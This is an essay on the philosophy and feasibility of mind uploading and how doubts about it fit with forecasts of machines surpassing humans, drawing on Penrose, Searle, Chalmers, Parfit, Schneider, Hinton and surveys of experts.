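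In *What are memories made of?*, Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025) surveyed 312 neuroscientists on some of these questions, including both experts on how the brain stores memories and general neuroscientists. About 70% agreed that long-term memories depend mainly on which neurons connect and how strongly, but there was no consensus on which physical features matter. The median respondent gave a 40% chance that an emulation could in theory be made from the structure of a preserved brain. The median estimates for the date of a successful emulation were about 2045 for the worm, 2065 for the mouse and 2125 for a human.

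The 40% figure probably combines answers from two camps. *How likely is brain preservation to work* reports answers to a related question, whether a well-preserved brain would retain long-term memories. The median was 41%, but the answers clustered around 10% and 75%. Kendziorra works for the European Biostasis Foundation, which supports preserving people in the hope of reviving them, so the team isn't neutral, although a date as late as 2125 does little to promote that goal. Sandberg was more hopeful in 2014, when he gave a 50% chance of human emulation by 2064.

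### Can a computer do what the brain does?

All the levels in the roadmap assume that brain activity is *computable*, meaning that some program could in principle reproduce it. Sandberg and Bostrom allow for exceptions that don't affect behaviour. The physicist Roger Penrose thinks that mathematical understanding is an exception that does affect behaviour.

His argument, which he gave in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and developed in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), uses a theorem that Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. A formal system is a set of axioms and mechanical rules for deriving theorems from them, so a computer can run one. Gödel showed that for any such system F that includes basic arithmetic, there is a sentence, G(F), that is true if and only if F can't prove it. If F is consistent (never proves a contradiction), it can't prove G(F), and G(F) is therefore true. Penrose argues roughly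 as follows:

1. Suppose that some formal system F captures everything human mathematicians can establish.
2. Mathematicians can see that their own methods are sound, so they can see that F is consistent.
3. They can therefore see that G(F) is true.
4. But F can't prove G(F), so it doesn't capture everything they can establish.

He concludes that mathematicians do something no computer can do.

Most critics reject step 2. Gödel's reasoning shows only that *if* F is consistent, then G(F) is true, and F can generally prove that too. To conclude that G(F) is true, mathematicians would have to know that F is consistent. A program that matched a human mathematician would be enormously long, and as the philosopher Hilary Putnam objected, nobody could read it and see that it was sound. Mathematicians might therefore be equivalent to F without ever being able to recognise that F describes them.

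Mathematicians' reasoning might also be inconsistent. Even a logician as careful as Gottlob Frege built his theory of arithmetic on axioms that looked obvious until Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in them. Penrose answers that mathematicians can correct such mistakes, and that he is concerned with what they can establish in principle. But that doesn't give them a way to know that F is consistent. In a 1995 reply to Penrose, Chalmers argued that assuming we know our own reasoning is sound leads to a contradiction by itself. If he is right, we should give up that assumption whether or not minds are computers.

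The argument is even weaker against an emulation, because an emulation would be a model of neurons, not a list of axioms. If the person whose brain was emulated sometimes believed false mathematical claims, an accurate emulation would too.

Penrose's argument also requires a physical process in the brain that no computer could reproduce. Ordinary quantum mechanics doesn't provide one, because computers can calculate it, however slowly. He therefore suggests that a future theory of quantum gravity will be uncomputable. He and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff think the relevant process takes place in microtubules, tiny tubes inside cells. The physicist Max Tegmark calculated in 2000 that such quantum states would break down in about 10⁻¹³ seconds or less, while neurons take thousandths of a second to fire. Hameroff and his colleagues dispute the calculation, but the theory has little evidence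 behind it, and few neuroscientists accept it.

Mandelbaum shows that a sceptic about uploading doesn't have to rely on Penrose's argument. Mandelbaum accepts, for the sake of argument, that everything neurons do is computable. But something can be computable in principle and still be far beyond any computer people will ever build, as simulating every molecule in the brain probably is.

### Would an emulation have experiences?

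Suppose engineers build an emulation that talks, jokes and remembers just as the original person did. The philosopher John Searle would say this doesn't show that the emulation has a mind. In a 1980 thought experiment, he imagined himself in a room with a rulebook for answering questions in Chinese, a language he didn't know. By following the rules, he could give answers as good as a native speaker's without understanding a word. He concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding.

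One early objection to Searle's argument was that the program might copy the firing of every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain, which is very close to brain emulation. Searle replied by imagining a man who operates a set of water pipes with a valve for each synapse. When the man opens and closes the right valves, the pipes go through the same pattern of activity as the speaker's brain, but Searle thought it obvious that neither the man nor the pipes would understand Chinese. He also argued that simulating a brain need not produce understanding, just as simulating a storm on a computer doesn't make anyone wet.

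Critics answer that the man is only one part of the system, and that a single neuron doesn't understand Chinese either. The example also depends on our intuitions, which are probably unreliable about something so strange. To keep up with a brain, the man would have to operate hundreds of trillions of valves, many of them several times a second.

Searle's comparison with a simulated storm is a better point, but it doesn't settle the matter. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, distinguishes between properties that depend on what a thing is made of and those that depend only on how its parts are organised. A simulated computer is a computer because computing depends only on organisation, whereas a simulated storm isn't wet. Searle's comparison works only if consciousness is more like wetness than like computing, which is the question in dispute.

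The neuroscientist Christof Koch bases a more specific doubt on *integrated information theory*, which Giulio Tononi developed. The theory identifies consciousness with a physical property called Φ (phi), the degree to which the parts of a system affect one another as a whole, beyond what they do separately. Φ depends on the hardware, not on the program. A neuron connects with thousands of others, while a transistor in an ordinary chip connects with only a few. Koch concludes that an ordinary computer would have hardly any consciousness even if it perfectly emulated a human brain. He allows that a machine could be conscious if its hardware were connected the way a brain is.

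The theory has some odd consequences. In 2014 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson showed that a simple grid of logic gates, doing nothing interesting, could have a higher Φ than a human brain. Tononi accepted this and said that such a grid would be conscious. In 2023 more than 100 researchers signed an open letter calling the theory pseudoscience. That was too harsh, but there is no agreement that the theory is right.

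Mandelbaum raises a similar doubt more cautiously. An emulation could be conscious on two of the three main theories of consciousness he considers. One holds that a mental state is conscious if the person has a thought about it, and the other that it is conscious if it is available to many parts of the mind at once, such as speech and reasoning. Both theories define consciousness by what a mental state does, which silicon could also do. On the third theory, which the philosopher Ned Block defends, consciousness depends on the particular biology of the brain.

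Block's evidence includes an experiment in which people briefly see three rows of four letters. If a signal then indicates which row to report, they can name three or four letters from that row, whichever it is. Without the signal, they can name only three or four of the 12. Block infers that they consciously saw all 12 but could report only a few, so being conscious of something can't be the same as having it available to report. Other researchers think that people saw most of the letters only vaguely. Mandelbaum claims only that nobody has ruled Block's theory out.

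Chalmers's reply to all such views is to imagine replacing the brain one neuron at a time. Each artificial part responds to its neighbours exactly as the old neuron did, so the person's behaviour never changes. At the end of the process the whole brain is artificial. He sees three possibilities for what happens to the person's consciousness on the way:

- It vanishes suddenly. Then replacing one tiny part, perhaps a single neuron, must turn a fully conscious person into one with no experience at all, which is hard to believe.
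- It fades. Then at some stage the person sees only in black and white, say, while sincerely praising the colours of a sunset. Their reasoning is intact, yet they are completely wrong about their own experience.
- It stays the same throughout. Chalmers thinks this by far the most plausible, and if it is right, the artificial brain is conscious.

A supporter of Koch's view has to accept that consciousness fades or vanishes, at least if the new parts are programs on an ordinary computer. This is less absurd than Chalmers makes it seem. In his example, the person is bound to go on praising the sunset whatever happens to their experience, so the praise is no evidence that the experience is still there. Some people blinded by brain damage also insist that they can see. But their reasoning is usually impaired too, while the person in Chalmers's example reasons as well as ever.

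The argument makes it hard to deny that an emulation could be conscious, but it isn't a proof. As Chalmers says, nobody knows how neurons produce consciousness either, and no instrument can detect it. The argument also assumes that the artificial parts are perfect replacements, so it doesn't apply to an emulation that leaves something out.

Mandelbaum adds that an emulation without feelings might have no desires and so might never do anything. Its makers would notice that it had failed to reproduce the person's behaviour, so this is a problem of practicability. Searle and Koch worry instead about a case in which nobody could tell that anything was missing.

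### Would the emulation be the same person?

The most likely early method of uploading would destroy the brain, because the scanner would have to slice it up. To see what might be wrong with this, Chalmers considers a scan that does no damage. Dave has a scan on Monday. On Tuesday, two conscious beings remember being Dave. BioDave has Dave's old body, and DigiDave runs on a computer.

BioDave seems to still be Dave, with his house, job and marriage, and DigiDave seems to be a copy. If so, it is hard to see how DigiDave would have been Dave if the scanner had destroyed the original brain. DigiDave would have been created in the same way and been exactly the same, and killing BioDave doesn't seem to turn a copy into the real person.

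Someone who believes in uploading has three main ways to reply. They can say that a person survives as their closest continuer, which is BioDave if he is alive and DigiDave if he isn't. But then whether DigiDave is Dave depends on what happened to somebody else. They can say that both are Dave, but then BioDave and DigiDave must be the same person, even though one might be asleep while the other is playing chess. Or they can say that Dave has split in two and survives in this way even if neither is strictly identical to him. Chalmers thinks the third reply is the best.

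Susan Schneider, a philosopher who discusses uploading in *Artificial You* (2019), accepts the argument against it. She mainly criticises the view, which she finds in Kurzweil, that a person is a pattern of information and survives wherever the pattern does. She objects that a pattern, unlike a person, can exist in any number of places at once. She adds that people, like other physical objects, normally follow a continuous path through space. When Dave is uploaded, his brain stays on the table while information about it travels to a computer, perhaps in another city, so nothing we would ordinarily call Dave makes the journey.

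Massimo Pigliucci, a philosopher and former biologist, reached a similar conclusion in a chapter for *Intelligence Unbound* (2014), which also includes Chalmers's paper. He regards destructive uploading as a technologically advanced form of suicide that leaves a copy behind. He also doubts that the copy would be conscious. He thinks consciousness is probably a biological process like photosynthesis, and a computer model of photosynthesis produces no sugar. Searle's storm example makes the same argument, and Chalmers's reply applies to both. But the point about suicide doesn't depend on this argument, because Dave could be dead even if DigiDave were fully conscious.

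Gradual uploading is a harder case for these sceptics. Suppose surgeons replace 1% of Dave's brain with an equivalent circuit every month for 100 months. It is hard to believe that any one of these operations kills him. If he survives each of them, he survives all 100, and ends up with an entirely artificial brain. If he stays awake throughout, his stream of consciousness could continue without interruption. Chalmers is reasonably confident that this would be a form of survival. He then imagines the process taking hours, minutes or seconds instead of years. If Dave survives all of these, it is hard to see why he would not survive an instant replacement, which is the same as destructive uploading.

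A sceptic might say that survival comes in degrees and that Dave slowly fades away, as a heap of sand does when someone removes the grains one by one. Chalmers answers that our brains replace their own matter over the years, and we don't usually conclude that we are slowly dying. A more promising objection is to accept gradual uploading but reject the last step. In a gradual replacement, each new part joins a working brain that is still mostly Dave's, which may be why he survives. An instant replacement has no such intermediate stages. Schneider's point about continuous paths also supports this distinction, at least if the new parts go into Dave's own skull.

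A variation makes even gradual uploading look less safe. Thomas Hobbes imagined someone saving a ship's old planks as carpenters replaced them, then using them to build a second ship. The surgeons could likewise keep every piece of Dave's brain and reassemble the pieces in a new body. There would again be two candidates, one with an unbroken stream of consciousness and one with all the original neurons. Anyone who thinks Dave survives gradual uploading would have to explain why the second man, who also remembers being Dave, isn't him.

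The philosopher Derek Parfit thought such puzzles show that we care about the wrong thing. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he imagined surgeons transplanting the two halves of a person's brain into two different bodies. If only one half survived, most people would say the person had survived with it. If both halves survive, the person can't be identical to both survivors, because the two survivors are not identical to each other. But it would be strange to regard this as being as bad as death, when each half is doing as well as it would have alone. Parfit concluded that what matters is *Relation R*, the continuation of a person's memories, intentions and character, rather than identity. A person can have this relation to more than one successor.

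If Parfit is right, Dave doesn't need to ask whether DigiDave will be him, because DigiDave will have his memories and finish his projects, and that is about as good as ordinary survival. Suppose, though, that the scanner was thought to be harmless but damaged BioDave's heart, and he has three days to live. Parfit considered a similar case and held that dying while one's replica lives on is also about as good as ordinary survival. Most people in BioDave's position would probably still be very frightened. Parfit would attribute their fear to a mistaken belief that there is some further fact about which one is really Dave, but the case can equally be a reason to doubt his theory.

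Philosophers tend to side with the sceptics. The 2020 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers asked whether mind uploading, in which a digital emulation replaces the brain, is survival or death. About 54% accepted or leaned towards death, and about 27% accepted or leaned towards survival. The rest gave other answers, such as that the question is too unclear or that there is no fact of the matter.

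The question doesn't separate doubts about identity from doubts about consciousness. A philosopher who thought the emulation would feel nothing would presumably answer "death", whatever they thought about copies. The survey's question about a teletransporter, which destroys a person and builds an exact duplicate out of new matter, helps a little. The duplicate has an ordinary living brain, so hardly anyone would doubt that it was conscious, yet about 40% chose death and 35% survival. Copying alone therefore seems to be enough for many philosophers to answer "death", and more do so when the copy is digital.

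## Can one expect superior machines and doubt mind uploading?

One can doubt mind uploading and still accept most forecasts about superior machines, because machines could surpass humans in every respect without anyone ever uploading a mind. But successful uploading would almost guarantee machines that surpass humans in some respects, so someone who thought machines would never surpass us at anything would find it hard to believe in uploading.

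Suppose engineers emulate the brain of a good accountant. If they run the emulation a thousand times faster than a brain, it does a year's work in under nine hours. They can also copy it, along with everything the accountant has learned, and set a thousand copies to work on a thousand companies' books. Genewein and colleagues note that an operator can stop a program, keep a backup and restart it when needed.

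This is only "almost" a guarantee because the first emulations might run more slowly than a brain, and computers might then stop improving. Even a fast emulation would be no cleverer than the accountant. Chalmers points out that, beyond a certain point, emulating a brain more accurately doesn't produce a more intelligent system. To surpass the best human minds, engineers would have to modify the emulation, or use it to learn how thinking works and then build something better. Uploading therefore leads easily to superiority at particular tasks, but general superiority requires further work.

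People can also disagree about whether an uploaded accountant is a machine that has surpassed humans or a human who has surpassed other humans. Kurzweil would presumably say the second, since he thinks people will eventually "be software, not hardware", as the philosopher John Searle quotes him in The New York Review of Books. Chalmers avoids the problem by stipulating that machines are compared with humans as they are now, and that anyone who thinks partly with nonbiological components counts as artificial.

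But a machine can surpass a person without copying that person's brain, as Deep Blue did when it beat Kasparov at chess. The blog post *We'll get brain-uploading about the time we get teleportation* (2015) explains that uploading has a much narrower target than AI. Its author would gain nothing from a scan that put somebody else's mind in the computer, or "a blank blob with a potential to learn", although a company trying to build AI would be very happy with the second result.

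### Two meanings of superiority and four denials

The table shows whether each kind of doubt about uploading conflicts with each meaning of "machines will surpass humans".

| The sceptic denies | Conflict with task-level superiority? | Conflict with general superiority? |
|---|---|---|
| Practicability: engineers can scan and model a brain in enough detail | No | No, although superior machines might do the engineering |
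| Computability: a computer can reproduce what the brain does | No, unless the task is the very thing the sceptic says no computer can do | Yes, if the reason is that no computer can do what human thought does |
| Consciousness: the emulation has experiences | No | Only if intelligence requires experience or understanding |
| Identity: the emulation is the original person | No | No |

Someone who expects machines to surpass humans only at particular tasks can doubt mind uploading with little difficulty. A chess program's victories are no evidence about whether anyone can scan a brain, or whether an emulation would feel anything or be the same person. They also don't show that a computer can do everything a brain does.

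Mathematics comes closest to being an exception, because Penrose thinks human mathematicians can establish truths that no computer can. Genewein and colleagues mention an AI project that produced hundreds of mathematical manuscripts, many of them formalised in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. The project doesn't refute Penrose, because a Lean proof is a derivation within a formal system, and he never denied that computers can produce those. But if machines eventually outdo mathematicians at all the mathematics they actually work on, the ability he describes will make little visible difference.

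Someone can consistently expect machines to surpass human intelligence overall and deny that mind uploading is practicable, because a machine can be better than people at a task and still fail at it. Nobody can emulate a human brain now. A machine that got much further than any team of neuroscientists would have surpassed them, even if it never produced a working emulation. Similarly, a computer may forecast the weather better than any human and still be unable to predict whether it will rain on a particular day next year.

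If someone doubts mind uploading because they think the mind is not fully computable, whether they can still expect superior machines depends on what they think is uncomputable. If no computer can do what human thought does, computers will always fall short of people at some kinds of thinking. A claim that machines will surpass people at "virtually all" tasks could still be true with one small exception, but Penrose couldn't treat mathematics as that exception, because he regards it as only the clearest example of human understanding in general. Another sceptic might think that an uncomputable process affects a person's moods without making the person better at anything. An emulation would then fail to match the original, but this would be no reason to doubt that computers could surpass people.

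A superior machine also doesn't have to be a computer. Chalmers replies to Penrose that if brains use physical processes that no program can reproduce, engineers might one day build devices that use them too. He gives a similar answer to the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who argued that people don't think by following symbolic rules. A machine doesn't have to think that way either, and today's leading models, which are large networks of simple units, mostly don't.

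Doubt about whether an upload would be the same person is the easiest to reconcile with expecting superior machines. Chalmers imagines a molecule-for-molecule identical twin who has all his abilities and the same kinds of experience. If someone killed Chalmers and spared the twin, Chalmers would still be dead. A system can therefore have all of a person's abilities, or greater ones, without being that person.

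### Searle on intelligence

Whether doubting machine consciousness conflicts with expecting machines to surpass human intelligence overall depends partly on what "intelligence" means. In his 1999 New York Review of Books article on Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, Searle accepted, for the sake of argument, all of Kurzweil's predictions about what computers would be able to do. He then argued that none of them mattered to the question of consciousness.

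Searle distinguishes two senses of "intelligent". In the psychological sense, he is more intelligent than his dog because he can have mental processes that the dog can't, and can use them to solve problems that the dog can't solve. A computer has no intelligence of this kind because it has no mental life. In the observer-relative sense, a machine is more intelligent than a person if it produces better results for the people who use it. Searle accepts that a pocket calculator is more intelligent than he is at arithmetic in this second sense.

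Searle illustrates the difference with a chess version of his Chinese room. With a good enough rulebook, the man inside wins his games without understanding anything about chess. So Searle's argument assumes that machines will win.

Searle can therefore expect machines to surpass people in the observer-relative sense and still deny that an upload would be conscious. He would also say that the machines had no intelligence in the psychological sense, even if they did every job better than people. His disagreement with Bostrom is mostly about the word "intelligence", since Bostrom defines superintelligence by performance. Chalmers likewise stipulates that intelligence is to be measured by behaviour, because machines whose output seemed superintelligent would transform the world whether or not they were conscious.

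Searle later extended his argument from the word "intelligence" to the danger machines pose. *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"* (Hibbard, 2014) quotes his review of Bostrom's book, which says that superintelligent computers killing us all by themselves "is not a real danger" because they have no real intelligence, motivation or agency. This doesn't follow, because Deep Blue beat Kasparov even though, in Searle's sense, it had no desire to.

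On other views, the two positions do conflict. In *Humans and Intelligent Machines*, Pearce (2020) argues that a full superintelligence would have to master the subjective side of the mind as well as the formal side. He thinks that software without experiences could never understand pleasure, pain or the unity of a conscious mind, and could not work them out by logic. Calling such software generally intelligent would be like calling a person who couldn't grasp basic arithmetic intelligent. Pearce also doubts that digital computers can support conscious minds, so he has to doubt both digital superintelligence and conscious uploads.

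His argument probably proves less than he wants. A scientist blind from birth can learn to predict which colours other people will confuse. If software could predict people's reports of their experiences better than they could, having those experiences might be the only task that its own lack of experience prevented it from doing well. A definition of general superiority that uses the words "virtually all" can allow for that exception.

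Dualists may face a more serious conflict if they think that an emulation couldn't be conscious because consciousness isn't physical, and that consciousness helps to control what people do. An emulation would then lack one of the causes of human behaviour and would act differently. Chalmers accepts that human-level AI might be impossible if nothing artificial could replace this cause. He sees little evidence for such a view, though he doesn't think the question is completely closed.

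### Would superintelligence make uploading possible?

Some reasons for doubting that emulation is practical may no longer apply once superintelligence arrives. Doubters often point to the enormous amount of work emulation would take, but a superintelligence would be far better than we are at neuroscience, microscopy and programming, and there could be many copies of it. This is a better objection to holding both beliefs than saying they contradict each other.

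A sceptic who doubts mind uploading mainly because of the labour involved can't also take an abundance of superior machines for granted. At the rate people managed for the fruit fly, checking a map of a human brain would take about 20 million person-years. A billion AI workers as good as the human checkers would finish in about a week, and that number of workers isn't absurd for a superintelligent economy. Genewein and colleagues calculate that if effective compute kept growing tenfold a year for another decade, developers could run ten billion AI instances for each one they can run today, though they stress that the trend may not last.

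Missing information is a different kind of obstacle. Nobody, however intelligent, can work out from a sum of 10 whether the original numbers were 3 and 7 or 4 and 6. Similarly, once a brain has decayed, the letters, photographs and other people's memories that remain would fit many different brains. A superintelligence could choose a likely one, but it couldn't know that it had chosen correctly. This is a very strong reason to doubt that anyone will upload people who died long ago. It doesn't apply to people who are alive when the technology arrives, and it may not apply to well-preserved brains.

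The difficulty with uploading a living brain is measuring it. The blog post *Your mind will not be uploaded* requires a simulation that accurately predicts how a particular person will behave. Building one would require measuring the state of that person's brain. *We’ll get brain-uploading about the time we get teleportation* says this state includes the arrangement of individual molecules and the concentration of ions in tiny compartments, all of which keep changing. If that much detail matters, even a superintelligence might be unable to record it before it changed, or without damaging the tissue.

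But nobody has shown that physics forbids a good enough measurement. Chalmers describes a possible method, nanotransfer, in which a tiny robot attaches to each neuron, learns to imitate it and eventually replaces it. The robots could work gradually and would never need to measure the whole brain at once. We have no idea how to build them, but a superintelligence might. Physical limits therefore give us reason to be unsure whether living people could be uploaded, but they don't prove it's impossible.

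Genewein and colleagues are similarly cautious, although they think AI might advance very far. They say that an artificial superintelligence would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent, and that progress far beyond human level would not guarantee that machines could "upload human brains", cure ageing or restore the climate. This claim is much weaker than predicting failure, but it answers anyone who thinks success would be automatic.

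Superior machines might also be able to upload people but never do it. Their owners might prefer other uses for the computers, or governments might ban the procedure. In a 2011 post reproduced on CodeProject, the science fiction writer Charles Stross predicted "a holy war to end holy wars" before uploading became widespread, because he thought uploading would contradict the doctrine of an immortal soul. Some of his readers replied that religions are more adaptable than he assumed.

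Better engineering doesn't resolve doubts about whether an upload would be conscious or would be the same person. If a perfect copy of Dave isn't Dave, a copy made by a superintelligence isn't Dave either.

A superior machine might say it had solved the philosophical problem of mind uploading, but we might not be able to check. Schneider and Mandik's *How Philosophy of Mind Can Shape the Future* (2018) imagines the year 2250, when enhanced people announce that the solution to the mind-body problem is obvious. The solution sounds like gibberish to everyone else, and they can't tell whether they are too limited to follow it or the enhanced people have made a mistake. Someone deciding whether to let a machine slice up their brain for uploading would have the same problem.

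### The numbers have to fit together

Suppose someone thinks there is an 80% chance that machines will have general superiority by 2100, but only a 5% chance that anyone will have uploaded a mind by then. If S stands for superiority and U for uploading, the chance of uploading is

P(U) = P(S) × P(U given S) + P(not S) × P(U given not S)

The last term can't be negative, so 0.8 × P(U given S) can be at most 0.05. Therefore

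P(U given S) ≤ 0.05 / 0.8 = 0.0625

This person must think that even if superior machines arrive by 2100, the chance of uploading by then is no more than 1 in 16. If people are unlikely to manage uploading without such machines, the chance will be close to 1 in 16.

These beliefs are consistent, but they rule out some others. For example, someone who thought superior machines would give us an even chance of uploading would have to put the overall chance at 40% or more.

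A figure as low as 1 in 16 (6.25%) doesn't require much pessimism about engineering. If superior machines arrive, computability might have a 90% chance, practicability by 2100 a 50% chance, consciousness 50% and identity 25%, each conditional on the earlier ones. The product is 5.6%, which is below 6.25%. But if "uploading" means only a working emulation, whether or not it is conscious or the same person, the first two figures give 45%. The overall chance would then be at least 0.8 × 45% = 36%, and 5% would be much too low. So anyone who gives uploading a low probability should explain which kind they mean.

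The expected date of superior machines also matters. If they are most likely to arrive in the 2090s, they may not have time to develop mind uploading before 2100. Someone who expects them by 2030 is allowing 70 years for the work, and to doubt uploading by 2100 needs a reason that more intelligence won't remove, such as a physical limit, a lasting ban, or doubts about consciousness or identity.

### Chalmers's emulation argument

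Sceptics about uploading may also lose one of the arguments for expecting superior machines in the first place. Chalmers uses brain emulation to argue that human-level AI is possible:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. Before long, we will have the capacity to emulate this machine.
3. If we emulate it, there will be AI.
4. Therefore, unless something prevents us from using this capacity, there will be AI before long.

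He defines a machine as a system whose parts interact according to laws, as the parts of the heart and other organs appear to do. He supports the second premise by saying that a computer can simulate physical processes as closely as we like, and that we keep getting better at understanding and simulating biology. The third follows from his definitions, because an emulation approximately reproduces the brain's behaviour and he measures intelligence by behaviour. According to LessWrong's summary of the argument, people argue most about whether an emulation could be conscious and whether intelligence needs consciousness. Measuring intelligence by behaviour avoids both questions.

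People who doubt only that an upload would be conscious, or that it would be the same person, can therefore accept the whole argument. An emulation that felt nothing, or that wrongly believed it was Dave, could still do Dave's job. But someone who denies that the brain is computable, or that emulating it is practicable, will normally reject the second premise and so can't use the argument.

People who doubt that mind uploading is practicable may still be able to rely on Chalmers's argument, depending on why they doubt it. The argument requires an emulation of a human brain, but it can be anyone's. If the problem is capturing the details that make one person different from another, engineers might still emulate a typical brain well enough for it to learn a job. The complaint that uploading would produce somebody else's mind is a doubt of this kind, and it leaves the argument nearly intact.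 If the problem is that nobody will ever understand how neurons behave, the sceptic can't rely on the argument at all.

Another reason to expect superior machines is Chalmers's argument from evolution, which produced human intelligence without copying a brain. A further reason is progress in machine learning, which was much weaker evidence in 2010, when Chalmers thought nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. He would have been surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, though he thought it more likely than not by 2100. Emulation helped his case because it offered a way to build AI without first discovering how intelligence works.

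Developers have since built systems that write good software and learn unfamiliar puzzle games about as efficiently as people do, without emulating anybody's brain. Someone who doubts that emulation is practicable therefore has less need of the emulation argument than in 2010 to expect superior machines. But these systems don't help someone who thinks no computer can do what human thought does, because machine learning runs on ordinary computers too. Such a person would have to expect superior machines of some other kind.

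Doubting mind uploading is also awkward for anyone who, like Kurzweil in 2005, expects superior machines mainly because neuroscientists will reverse-engineer the brain. Research that explained how brains think would probably remove at least some of the obstacles to emulating one. The remaining doubts would have to be about copying a particular person's brain, or about consciousness or identity.

### Hinton's mortal computation

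Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, gives an argument that could lead someone both to expect superior machines and to doubt mind uploading. *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* (Hinton, 2023) starts from the fact that digital software is separate from its hardware. Exactly the same model can run on physically different computers, which Hinton says makes it immortal. This requires a lot of energy and very precise manufacturing.

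The alternative is to give up this separation, as biology does. A system can learn to exploit the peculiarities of one piece of analog hardware, which works with continuously varying quantities instead of ones and zeros. This takes very little power. But what the system has learned works properly only on that hardware, so the knowledge is lost when the hardware fails. Hinton calls this *mortal computation*.

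He thinks the digital approach gives machines a great advantage over us. In a June 2025 interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2025), he explained that people share knowledge through sentences, and the listener's brain has to work out from them how to change its connections. Copies of a digital model can share the changes themselves, which is far quicker. He called digital intelligence "far superior" in this respect and said we were "about to produce things more intelligent than ourselves". In the abstract of another talk, on the Lifeboat Foundation's site, he says more cautiously that digital computation "may soon be much more intelligent than us".

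If brains are mortal in this sense, engineers couldn't upload a person just by copying the strengths of the connections between neurons into a computer, because those strengths would be right only for that person's neurons. MIT Sloan quotes Hinton on digital systems: "So we've got immortality, but it's not for us." He doesn't say outright there that uploading is impossible. A commenter on *Hinton*, a 2023 post by the forum user the gears to ascension, understood him to have dismissed uploading as ridiculous in a talk and asked why. Because that account is second-hand, it is safer to attribute to Hinton the argument about connection strengths than a flat denial that uploading is possible.

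The argument implies that uploading would be harder but doesn't rule it out, since an emulation could include each neuron's peculiarities as well as the strengths of its connections. But engineers would first need to know those peculiarities, and the brain may hold no record of them. Hinton says that a mortal computer needs a way of learning that works without a good model of its own hardware, so a brain can function without any description of how its neurons differ. Engineers could avoid the problem by training a computer to imitate the person's responses, but the result might be more like a chatbot trained on a diary than an emulation.

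### Who holds which combination

Every combination of the two views has a defender:

| | Open to uploading | Sceptical about uploading |
|---|---|---|
| **Expects superior machines** | Kurzweil, Hanson, Chalmers | Schneider, Hinton |
| **Doubts superior machines** | Stross | Penrose, Pearce |

Searle is missing because his row depends on which sense of "intelligence" one uses, though he would be in the right-hand column either way. He accepts that people might build a conscious artificial brain, but he thinks it would need the same causal powers as a real brain, and that no program has those merely by running.

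Schneider is the most explicit in expecting superior machines while doubting uploading. In a Nautilus interview soon after AlphaGo's success, she agreed with Kurzweil that the next twenty years would probably bring AGI and that superintelligence would follow. But she said of uploading, "You wouldn't be conscious, and it wouldn't be you," and called it suicide.

Her reasons are more tentative than that. She said uploads may not be conscious if AIs that seem conscious aren't, and that even if those AIs are conscious, an upload might be only a digital copy of someone who has died. She also said it was too early to tell whether machines could be conscious. Neither doubt depends on how capable machines become, so she can expect superintelligence and still hold both.

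In their 2018 chapter, Schneider and Mandik say silicon appears to be a better medium for processing information than the brain, partly because neurons fire at most about 200 times a second. They distinguish cautious people, who would refuse to leave the brain behind until someone confirms that consciousness survives the change, from "metaphysically daring" people, who would accept the risk. Mandik argues that daring people, who would make many backup copies of themselves, might come to outnumber cautious ones. Uploading could then become normal even if nobody ever found out whether people survive it.

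Kurzweil expects both superior machines and uploading, and his forecasts tend to combine the two. In *Ray Kurzweil*, an episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, he says that by 2045 we will be able to multiply our intelligence "many millions fold". He says "we" because he expects people to have merged with AI by then.

The economist Robin Hanson also accepts both, but he expects uploading to come first. In his 1994 essay "If Uploads Come First" and his 2016 book *The Age of Em*, he describes an economy in which emulations of people do nearly all the work because they are faster and cheaper than humans. According to a comment on the CodeProject copy of Stross's post, Hanson had also explained why he didn't believe in a singularity through self-improving AI. Someone can therefore expect uploading to produce superior machines while doubting that self-improving AI will, though that is the route most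 other forecasters have in mind.

Chalmers fits only loosely among those who expect superior machines and doubt mind uploading. He is inclined to think people would survive destructive uploading, but is unsure enough that he would hesitate to try it. He is more confident about the intelligence explosion. On a page of his *papers on AI and computation*, he says the argument for it "holds up pretty well".

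Penrose rejects both superior machines and uploading if the machine has to be a computer. But his theory allows for a superior machine of another kind, so his place in the table is somewhat uncertain.

Stross holds the most surprising combination of views. In the CodeProject post, he calls superintelligent AI unlikely but uploading "not obviously impossible". His main reason for doubting superintelligence is that people want machines that recognise their needs and do useful work, not machines with motives of their own, such as a self-driving car that argues about where to go. That is a reason companies might not build a humanlike mind, but it doesn't show that their machines couldn't outperform people. One commenter added that he could name half a dozen people, himself included, who would build such a mind tomorrow if they could.

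If uploading almost guarantees machines that surpass humans in some respects, Stross's position should be hard to maintain. Another commenter made nearly this point, saying that if computers kept getting faster, uploaded people could run much faster than real time. Stross replied that chips were already close to their physical limits. An emulation that ran only at ordinary speed would not outpace anyone, but its owner could still make a thousand copies of the world's best engineer, which no human company can do.
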